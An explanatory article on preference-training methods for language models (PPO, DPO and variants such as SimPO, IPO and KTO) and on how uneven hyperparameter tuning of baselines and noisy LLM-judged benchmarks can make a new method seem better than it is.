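# How baseline tuning decides whether new alignment methods beat DPO and PPO

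## How preference training with PPO, DPO and hidden-state targets works

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses instead of single correct answers. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and usually a round of imitation training. The two standard methods have been proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and both are still in use. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and video games; others later applied it to language models. DPO, from 2023, has the same goal but doesn't use reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on the subject, Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025 trained with DPO or a close relative, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, though Lambert thinks most labs now have the engineering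 resources to reach higher peak performance by other means.

Researchers who propose a new method normally compare it with PPO, DPO or both. The established method is called the baseline, and someone must choose its settings, including how large each update is, how tightly to hold the model near its starting point, and what data to train on. A reported win may therefore come from the new method or from poor settings for the baseline. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what the settings do.

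### From preference pairs to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred or "chosen" response $y_w$, and a dispreferred or "rejected" response $y_l$. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) list people, other language models and votes on public web posts as possible sources of the ranking. They obtained 60,908 pairs with GPT-4's judgements from UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used collections.

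Before preference training, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. Long responses therefore tend to have lower totals than short ones, and some of DPO's rivals try to correct for this length effect.

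To get from pairs to numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

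When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the first is preferred is 50%. If its reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because only the difference between them matters. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually start from the SFT model and fit it with an output layer that produces one number per response. They then train it on preference pairs by minimising

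$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which falls as the score of the chosen response rises above the score of the rejected one.

### The RLHF objective and one step of PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

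Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

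This objective is not directly differentiable because the policy samples discrete tokens. PPO gets around this by treating each token as an action and each unfinished response as a state.

The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. Each token's reward includes a KL penalty, $-\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t))$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. Only the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

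A single score for a whole response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model $V(s_t)$, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given point. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus that prediction, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, so a positive advantage means the reward was higher than predicted. Most implementations use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, in which a parameter λ controls the mix of observed rewards and the value model's later predictions.

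Then comes the update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that produced the batch, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

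With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old one, and a token with a negative advantage stops at 0.8 times. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the correction keeps its full weight. The value model also takes a step to reduce the squared error of its predictions, and the loop starts again with fresh samples.

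The denominator of that ratio comes from the policy that generated the batch, and the reference model enters only through the KL penalty. The clip therefore limits how far the policy can move on one batch, while β, the weight on the KL penalty, limits how far it can drift from the reference model over the whole run. If each batch gets a single gradient step, the ratio is still 1 when the step is taken, so the clip has no effect. It matters when the same samples are used for several steps.

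Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. With the clip, it was 0.76 with ε at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. These tasks are very different from text tasks, but the experiments in the first PPO paper already included a search over settings and showed that they mattered.

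For language models, the loop takes a lot of compute. It uses four networks (policy, reference, reward and value), and Ivison and colleagues found that sampling the responses took more than 95% of training time.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same RLHF objective and observe that, for any reward $r$, its exact solution has a known form:

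$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We can see why by substituting this $\pi^*$ into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Nobody can compute the partition function $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response.

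Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences is the DPO loss:

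$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(x,y_w) - \beta\, h(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β times a log-ratio in place of the reward. Training is then ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, and β still controls how readily the policy moves away from the reference model.

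The derivation shows that DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution if Bradley-Terry describes the preferences correctly, but not that training with them will produce the same model. On a finite dataset, PPO keeps collecting scores for the current policy's responses, while DPO uses only responses that existed before training began. Experiments are needed to determine which does better in practice.

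### What offline variants and hidden-state methods change

DPO is an offline objective, a loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, and researchers have since proposed many others. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out that DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable relative to the reference model, whereas generation depends only on the policy's probabilities. In their runs, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training. SimPO therefore drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ. The two methods also use β on different scales, because SimPO multiplies it by an average over tokens and DPO by a sum. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. For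 a 200-token response, a SimPO β of 2 puts a weight of 0.01 on each token.

In the table of the main objectives, $h$ is the log-ratio in the DPO loss, as before, $p = \exp\big(\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$ is the length-normalised probability, and $o = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ is its log-odds. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Difference from DPO |
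|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)$ | |
| IPO | $\big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | Aims at a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one |
| R-DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l + \alpha \lvert y_w \rvert - \alpha \lvert y_l \rvert)$ | Penalises length |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\, \sigma(\beta h_w - z) - \lambda_l\, \sigma(z - \beta h_l)$ | Scores each response separately, so it can use unpaired data |
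| CPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | No reference model; adds an SFT term |
| ORPO | $-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | No reference model; SFT and preference training in one stage |
| ASFT | $-\log p_w - \lambda\,[\log \sigma(o_w) + \log \sigma(-o_l)]$ | As ORPO, but scores each response separately |
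| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta \log p_w - \beta \log p_l - \gamma)$ | No reference model; length-normalised; margin γ |

In the KTO row, $z$ is β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. Meng and colleagues print the second KTO term with a plus sign, but minimising that loss would make rejected responses more likely, so the term has a minus sign here.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, divide such losses into pairwise and pointwise. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise because their preference term depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. ASFT is pointwise because it pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, regardless of the gap. This is the only difference between the ORPO and ASFT rows.

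Hidden-state methods act on a model's activations, or hidden states, which are the vectors each layer computes for each token, rather than on the output probabilities used by the losses above. Typically, the researcher runs the model on preferred and dispreferred material, which can come from preference pairs, records the activations at certain layers, and takes the average difference as a direction $v$. The researcher can then train the model until its activations match the original ones shifted along $v$, for instance by minimising $\lVert h^{(k)}_\theta - (h^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha v) \rVert^2$ at layer $k$ (where $h^{(k)}$ now stands for activations). This is the general idea of RAHF. Alternatively, the researcher can leave the weights unchanged and add $\alpha v$ to the activations whenever the model generates text. The training loss contains no term for whether the chosen response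 has become more probable than the rejected one, so its effect on the text is indirect and depends on the choice of layers and the strength $\alpha$.

### The tests

Most comparisons between these methods use another language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also found that model judges could be swayed by the order and length of the answers. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded answers with a reworded copy of a list already there, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%.

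MT-Bench comes from the same paper and has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In the version most papers use, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the response of the model in training with that of a fixed opponent. The score is the win rate, which is the judge's average preference for the model in training. Version 1 uses GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the opponent. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. The two versions produce very different scores for the same model, and the choice of judge matters as much as the choice of opponent. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page, warns against comparing results from the newer GPT-4.1 judge with the published leaderboard. On the short version 1 leaderboard, standard errors range from 0.7 to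 1.7 points, excluding the fixed opponent's, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The larger defect was length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, and moved its version 2 win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% merely by asking for concise or for detailed answers. Their remedy is a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

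$$\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the model, $b$ the opponent, $z$ their responses, std the spread of the length differences and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as its opponent's. Under it the same concise and detailed prompts moved GPT-4 Turbo only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That is a large reduction in the bias, though not its removal.

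Arena-Hard is a harder set of 500 prompts, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena user prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo to rate qualities such as specificity and complexity. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314 on a five-point scale, twice, with the order swapped, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 judgements into a win rate. Li and colleagues also measured the share of pairs among 20 leading models that each test could separate, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench, so two methods that tie on MT-Bench may well differ.

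Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) assembled GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the standard solutions take two to eight calculations, and 1,000 of the problems are for testing. The score is the share of correct final answers, so no judge is needed. Ivison and colleagues, for example, show the model eight worked examples and take the last number in its response as the answer. With 1,000 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

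Some papers instead report Elo ratings, which use pairwise judgements to place many models on one scale. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, where users send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In the usual convention, a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400})$, so a lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate and a lead of 400 means 91%. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward expressed in different units.

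### The settings left to the experimenter

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as removing the need for "significant hyperparameter tuning", or extensive searching over settings. DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but it still has some, including several that every method shares: the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size, the number of passes over the data, and whether to train all the weights or only the small added matrices of LoRA. The temperature at test time, which sets how random the sampled answers are, is also a choice. Meng and colleagues searched five temperatures for DPO on one of their models and then used the same value for every method.

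As a result, runs of the same method can be quite different. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three passes over the data, while Meng and colleagues trained it for one. The table gives the settings specific to each method, with values from those two papers.

| Method | Settings to choose | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | Ivison and colleagues: 0.01, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
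| PPO | Reward model and its training data; prompts; β; clip range ε; λ; weight of the value loss; how to initialise the value model; sampling temperature; responses per prompt; updates per batch | Ivison and colleagues: β 0.05, or 0.0325 with a larger reward model; ε 0.2; λ 0.95; value-loss weight 0.1; temperature 0.7; learning rate $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| IPO | τ | Meng and colleagues searched 0.01 to 1.0 |
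| R-DPO | β, α | Meng and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.1, α from 0.05 to 1.0 |
| KTO | β, $\lambda_w$, $\lambda_l$ | Meng and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.1, with both weights at 1.0 |
| CPO | β, λ | Meng and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.1, with λ at 1.0 |
| ORPO | λ | Meng and colleagues searched 0.1 to 2.0 |
| SimPO | β, γ | Meng and colleagues searched β at 2.0 and 2.5, γ from 0.3 to 1.6 |
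| Hidden-state methods | Layers; how to extract the direction; strength α; for trained versions, the learning rate | Vary with the method |

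## What makes a comparison with DPO or PPO fair

A paper that proposes a new preference method, call it N, usually reports that N scored some number of points above DPO, and readers take away that N is better than DPO. The score alone doesn't support that. Written out, the argument is:

1. N scored g points above DPO on a test.
2. The DPO run was near its peak score, the best that DPO reaches over a sensible range of settings.
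3. Both methods had the same preference data and the same starting model.
4. The metric used to choose the settings did not favour one of the methods.
5. The gap g exceeds the noise from random seeds and judges.
6. Therefore N is better than DPO, at least for this model, this data and this test.

The same list applies when the baseline is PPO instead of DPO. It doesn't require N to be near its best performance, because if N wins with poor settings, better settings would only widen its lead. If N loses, nobody can conclude that DPO is better until N has been properly tuned too.

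### How the premises fail

The premise about the peak score is the easiest to miss because a results table doesn't show whether it holds. DPO's results depend heavily on its settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst settings for one model, while DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points. A weak baseline can also change which method wins. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) covers algorithms that learn from fixed datasets to control simulated robots and play video games. It compares results from published code, run with the recommended settings or the closest available ones, with results from the team's own tuned runs. On the 49 datasets common to both, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ after tuning.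 These experiments didn't involve language models, but they relied on the same inference from a method's score to its quality.

Two offline objectives are usually easy to train on the same data, but this is harder when methods take different inputs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics. The preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers, while SFT learned from the dataset's reference solutions. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4% and DPO 49.1%, but some of that gap may come from the training text rather than the method.

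A new method may also beat DPO only because it trains longer. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model once with DPO or SimPO, then started again from the original model and ran DPO with the trained one as the reference. That takes two training runs, so they also gave plain DPO two passes over the data. Longer training alone didn't explain Pre-DPO's gain. On a small Llama base model, the second pass raised DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 10.5 to 11.0, while Pre-DPO scored 12.5. On the instruction-tuned version, it lowered DPO's score from 36.3 to 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3.

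The metric used to choose settings can make a comparison unfair even when every method has been tuned. For example, a researcher might choose DPO's settings by the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs and N's by win rate. Mahadik and colleagues tested the loss as a guide, scoring settings on chat tests from 0 for the best setting tried to 1 for the worst. The setting with the lowest loss scored 0.62 on average, and for the smallest model it was the worst one tried. The best setting also depends on the test. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the chat tests and five times higher on a set of fixed-answer tests.

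Changing the judge seems less harmful. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) takes its DPO and SimPO settings from Meng and colleagues but replaces the GPT-4 Turbo judge with DeepSeek-V3. When Mahadik and colleagues had two judges rank the same nine DPO settings, the rank correlation was 0.90 or higher for every model except the smallest, where it was −0.27. The new judge is therefore probably a minor problem for models of ordinary size, and the bigger concern is that the copied settings may not suit the new runs.

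Choosing settings on the same test that supplies the final score can also inflate that score, because the settings that score best in a search are partly lucky. The optimizer benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) prevents this by picking settings on validation data and scoring them on test data.

Scores also vary with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the seed, and got 16.45% and 12.43%. Earlier runs in the same study had shown almost no variation, and DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% under three seeds. The training code had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so those three runs were in effect the same experiment. After the fix, the average was 49.1%.

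LLM judges also add noise to the scores. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that when GPT judged identical answers again, AlpacaEval 2 scores varied notably more than MT-Bench scores. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) gives standard errors of 1 to 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. If two scores each have a standard error of 1.5 and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.1, so a gap of less than about 4 points is compatible with no difference between the models. Because both models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt might detect a smaller gap, but few papers report such a comparison.

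Some gains are too large for seed variation to explain. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the new method leads DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, and the standard deviation across three seeds is 0.3 to 0.5. But repeating runs over seeds doesn't show whether DPO was close to its best score, since repeating a poor setting gives a precise estimate of a poor score. Omi and colleagues compared the effects of settings and seeds in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 92% of them the choice of settings changed the score more than the seed did. A careful study needs to check both. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) swept settings for DPO, PPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO without a value model), plotted every run in the sweep, and repeated the methods over five seeds.

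### Three meanings of "the same conditions"

When researchers write that they compared methods under the same conditions, they may mean any of three things. They may have run every method with the same settings, such as β and the learning rate. They may have given each method the same amount of search to find its own settings. Or they may have tuned each method until more search stopped helping, then compared the best scores.

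Identical settings are a good choice when only one thing changes and the settings keep their meaning, such as when a researcher runs DPO on two datasets of the same kind. They can be badly unfair when the loss changes, because β may then mean something different. Li used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and we can work out what that β does in three of them.

DPO weights the gradient from each preference pair in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta\,(h_w - h_l))$, where $h_w - h_l$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the model learns the pair. With β at 0.1, it reaches 0.25 when the gap is $\ln 3 / 0.1 \approx 11$. For responses of 200 tokens, that is 0.055 per token, or a shift of about 6% in each token's probability relative to the other response. A model can make that shift quickly, and DPO then gives relatively more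 weight to pairs the model hasn't learned.

SimPO applies β to a per-token average, so at the same β its push falls to 0.25 only when the average gap reaches 11 per token, even with no margin γ. A typical chosen token would then be about 59,000 times as probable as a typical rejected one. No usable model reaches that gap, so the loss hardly flattens, and easy pairs keep pushing the model about as hard as difficult ones until the end of training. IPO, by contrast, stops widening the gap too early. It targets a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at this β, and pushes the model back if the gap grows larger, whereas DPO's push at a gap of 5 is still 0.38.

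β values can be misleading in other papers too. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists β = 5 for DPO, which would tie the model extremely tightly to the reference model under the ordinary DPO loss. But its loss is divided by response length, so for a 200-token response the weight is 0.025 per token, a quarter of what β = 0.1 gives in ordinary DPO. The best β can also differ between methods that use the same formula. Pre-DPO uses the DPO loss with a different reference model, and Pan and colleagues found its best β between 0.05 and 0.2, while plain DPO did best between 0.005 and 0.05. Using the same β for both would probably have hurt one of them.

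Equal search effort avoids this problem but requires a way to measure effort. *PyHopper* (2022), which describes a tuning tool, warns that unequal tuning budgets introduce a hidden bias and suggests giving each method the same running time, number of tuning steps, or list of candidate settings. These can lead to different budgets. In the runs timed in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), PPO took 58.1 GPU-hours, including its reward model, and DPO took 18.7. Equal running time would allow roughly three DPO runs for every PPO run. An equal number of runs would give PPO about three times the compute but still explore its settings less thoroughly, because PPO has many more of them. A shared list of candidate settings brings back the problem with β.

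Most readers who ask whether one method is better than another want to compare peak scores, which are the hardest to establish. If the best setting found is at the edge of the range searched, a better one may lie just outside. Omi and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often the top tenth of their runs had a setting near an edge with how often all runs did. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, so their ranges were probably wide enough. They also found that the best score on robot-control tasks rose little after 25 to 50 tries, while the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a search long enough to find good settings for every method can still be too short to rank them.

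### What a search is worth

Suppose N and DPO are equally good. Across the settings in its range, each method's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The researcher tries n settings for N, reports the best, and runs DPO once. If the chance that one random setting scores below y is $F(y)$, the chance that all n do is $F(y)^n$, and for the normal distribution the expected best is

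$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n s, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz,$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The constant $c_n$ is 0 for one try, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With s at 3 points, twenty tries for N and one for DPO produce an expected gain of 1.87 × 3, or about 5.6 points, between two methods that are equally good. A spread of 3 points isn't extravagant, given that DPO in *LSC-DPO* (2026) scores 19.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with β at 0.01 and 8.7 with β at 0.1.

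The direction of the result is even more predictable than its size. Each of the 21 runs in this example is equally likely to be the best, so the single DPO run has a 1 in 21 chance of coming out on top, and N "wins" about 95% of the time. These odds require only that the runs be independent draws from the same distribution, without ties. The distribution doesn't have to be normal.

The 5.6 points depend on more, and most of the assumptions make the figure too high for a real paper.

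- The twenty settings are independent draws. On a grid, neighbouring settings score alike, so twenty runs are worth fewer than twenty draws.
- The DPO setting is a random pick from the range. A researcher who copies a sensible setting starts above the mean, although a setting copied from a very different model or dataset can start below it.
- Scores have no ceiling. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), results near the optimum follow a different curve, a "noisy quadratic" with a best attainable value, so the normal formula promises too much from long searches.
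- All of s comes from the settings. If seeds and judges contribute 1.5 of the 3 points (as standard deviations, which combine by their squares), about 1.4 of the 5.6 points are luck and would vanish if the researcher ran the winning setting again.

Researchers can use their own results instead of assuming a normal distribution. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes that papers report the expected best validation score for each number of tries, which a single round of random search is enough to estimate. A reader could then compare two methods at five tries or at fifty. These estimates come from a sample of runs, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) examines the bias and other errors of the available formulas.

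The calculation can also show that uneven tuning is unlikely to explain a method's gain. He et al. propose Ultra-DPO, which extends DPO with a reward on new responses sampled from the model, and they report the hyperparameter search range for each method. The table gives the number of hyperparameter combinations, the constant $c_n$ for that number, and the win rate against the SFT model on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

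| Method | Combinations in the range | $c_n$ | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-DPO | 100 | 2.51 | 87.8 |
| SimPO | 120 | 2.57 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 24 | 1.95 | 84.3 |
| IPO | 20 | 1.87 | 84.5 |
| PPO | 15 | 1.74 | 80.9 |

If He and colleagues ran every combination, Ultra-DPO had four times as many tries as DPO. That gives it an advantage of 0.56s, so s would have to exceed 6 points to produce the whole 3.5-point gap. SimPO had the largest range and finished behind DPO. The unequal search may have helped Ultra-DPO a little, but is a poor explanation for the result. The comparison with PPO is less secure because PPO had the fewest combinations, which covered only β and the learning rate, and its win rate varied most across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

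### Two protocols

According to their appendix, Pan and colleagues first fixed the learning rate at $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0, and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They then tried four other learning rates on each method's two best settings. For each starting model, DPO got 7 + 8 = 15 runs and SimPO got 12 + 8 = 20. This is close to equal effort, because going from 15 runs to 20 adds 0.13s, or 0.4 points when s is 3.

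It is less clear whether the search found the best settings. SimPO's best β was 2.5 on all four models, the higher of the two values tried, and 9 of the 16 winning learning rates were the highest on the list. DPO's best β was 0.005 on both base models, the lowest value tried. SimPO beat DPO on those same two models, by 13.1 to 10.5 and by 34.7 to 24.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, perhaps because DPO needed a lower β. On the two instruction-tuned models, DPO's best β lay inside the range and DPO was slightly ahead. Pan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the preference pairs for the base models differ more in length, which gives SimPO's length normalisation more to correct. Both explanations fit the scores, and a few DPO runs with β below 0.005 would help to distinguish them.

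Searching β first and the learning rate afterwards can miss a good combination if the two interact, so Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching them jointly. Pan and colleagues don't name the score they used to choose settings in their searches, so a reader can't check whether it favoured one method.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compare PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO without proposing a new method. They measure factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. For PPO, they used the set-up from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project, and tuned only the KL penalty. They kept the divergence from the reference model below 6 because false refusals on the evaluation set rose steeply above that. For the other three methods, they list one setting each and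 report no search. They set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO and ORPO, and used different learning rates.

This protocol doesn't fit any of the three kinds of comparison. The settings aren't identical, the effort wasn't equal as far as the paper reports it, and nothing indicates that any method was near its peak. The tuning criterion, the false refusal rate, is also one of three components of the safety score. The advantage this gave can't have been large, because at low sampling temperature every method refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests. The methods differed much more in how often their models complied with harmful requests. On one test set, ORPO's model complied 50% of the time, KTO's 37%, DPO's 3% and PPO's 0.4%. These gaps between particular models don't establish that ORPO is a less safe method than DPO, because each figure comes from one untuned setting and ORPO might do much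 better with another. The broader conclusion, that no method wins on every dimension, is more believable because it depends less on how well the baselines were tuned, though a tuned comparison could overturn it too.

### The case for default settings

Many researchers run baselines at default settings on purpose. Li did this for 20 DPO variants, arguing that practitioners use the methods this way and that a separate sweep for each variant would multiply the number of runs. (The default β of 0.1 for SimPO is odd, though, because it is far below the range Meng and colleagues recommend.) The argument is reasonable. At the run times He and colleagues report, trying all 15 of their PPO combinations would take about 700 GPU-hours, and trying all 24 for DPO would take about 450. Someone who can do only one run cares much more about the score a method typically reaches than about its best score.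 *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) likewise argues that an optimizer that is good enough without much tuning can be a more attractive choice than one that does better after a long search. The 2023 optimizer benchmark accordingly has separate rules for methods that get 20 tuning trials and methods that must tune themselves in what amounts to one trial.

If a new method N beats DPO when both run at their default settings, someone who doesn't plan to tune either will probably do better with N. This result doesn't support the claim that N's loss function is better than DPO's, or that DPO can't reach the same score. A researcher with the budget for a hyperparameter sweep, or a laboratory choosing a method for a large training run, needs to compare the best scores the methods reach after tuning.

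Comparing two methods at their default settings shows which works better without tuning only if both settings really are defaults. If researchers try twenty settings of a new method on a benchmark and publish the best one as the recommended setting, that "default" has the full benefit of tuning on that benchmark. DPO's default was chosen by other people using a different model and dataset, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine DPO settings on one dataset could be the worst on another. A fair test of defaults would use a model and a dataset on which nobody had tuned either method.

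## How learning rate and β change a DPO result

Anyone running DPO as a baseline must choose at least a learning rate and a value of β. Both affect how far the model moves from the reference model, but in different ways, as the gradient of the DPO loss shows.

### The gradient, term by term

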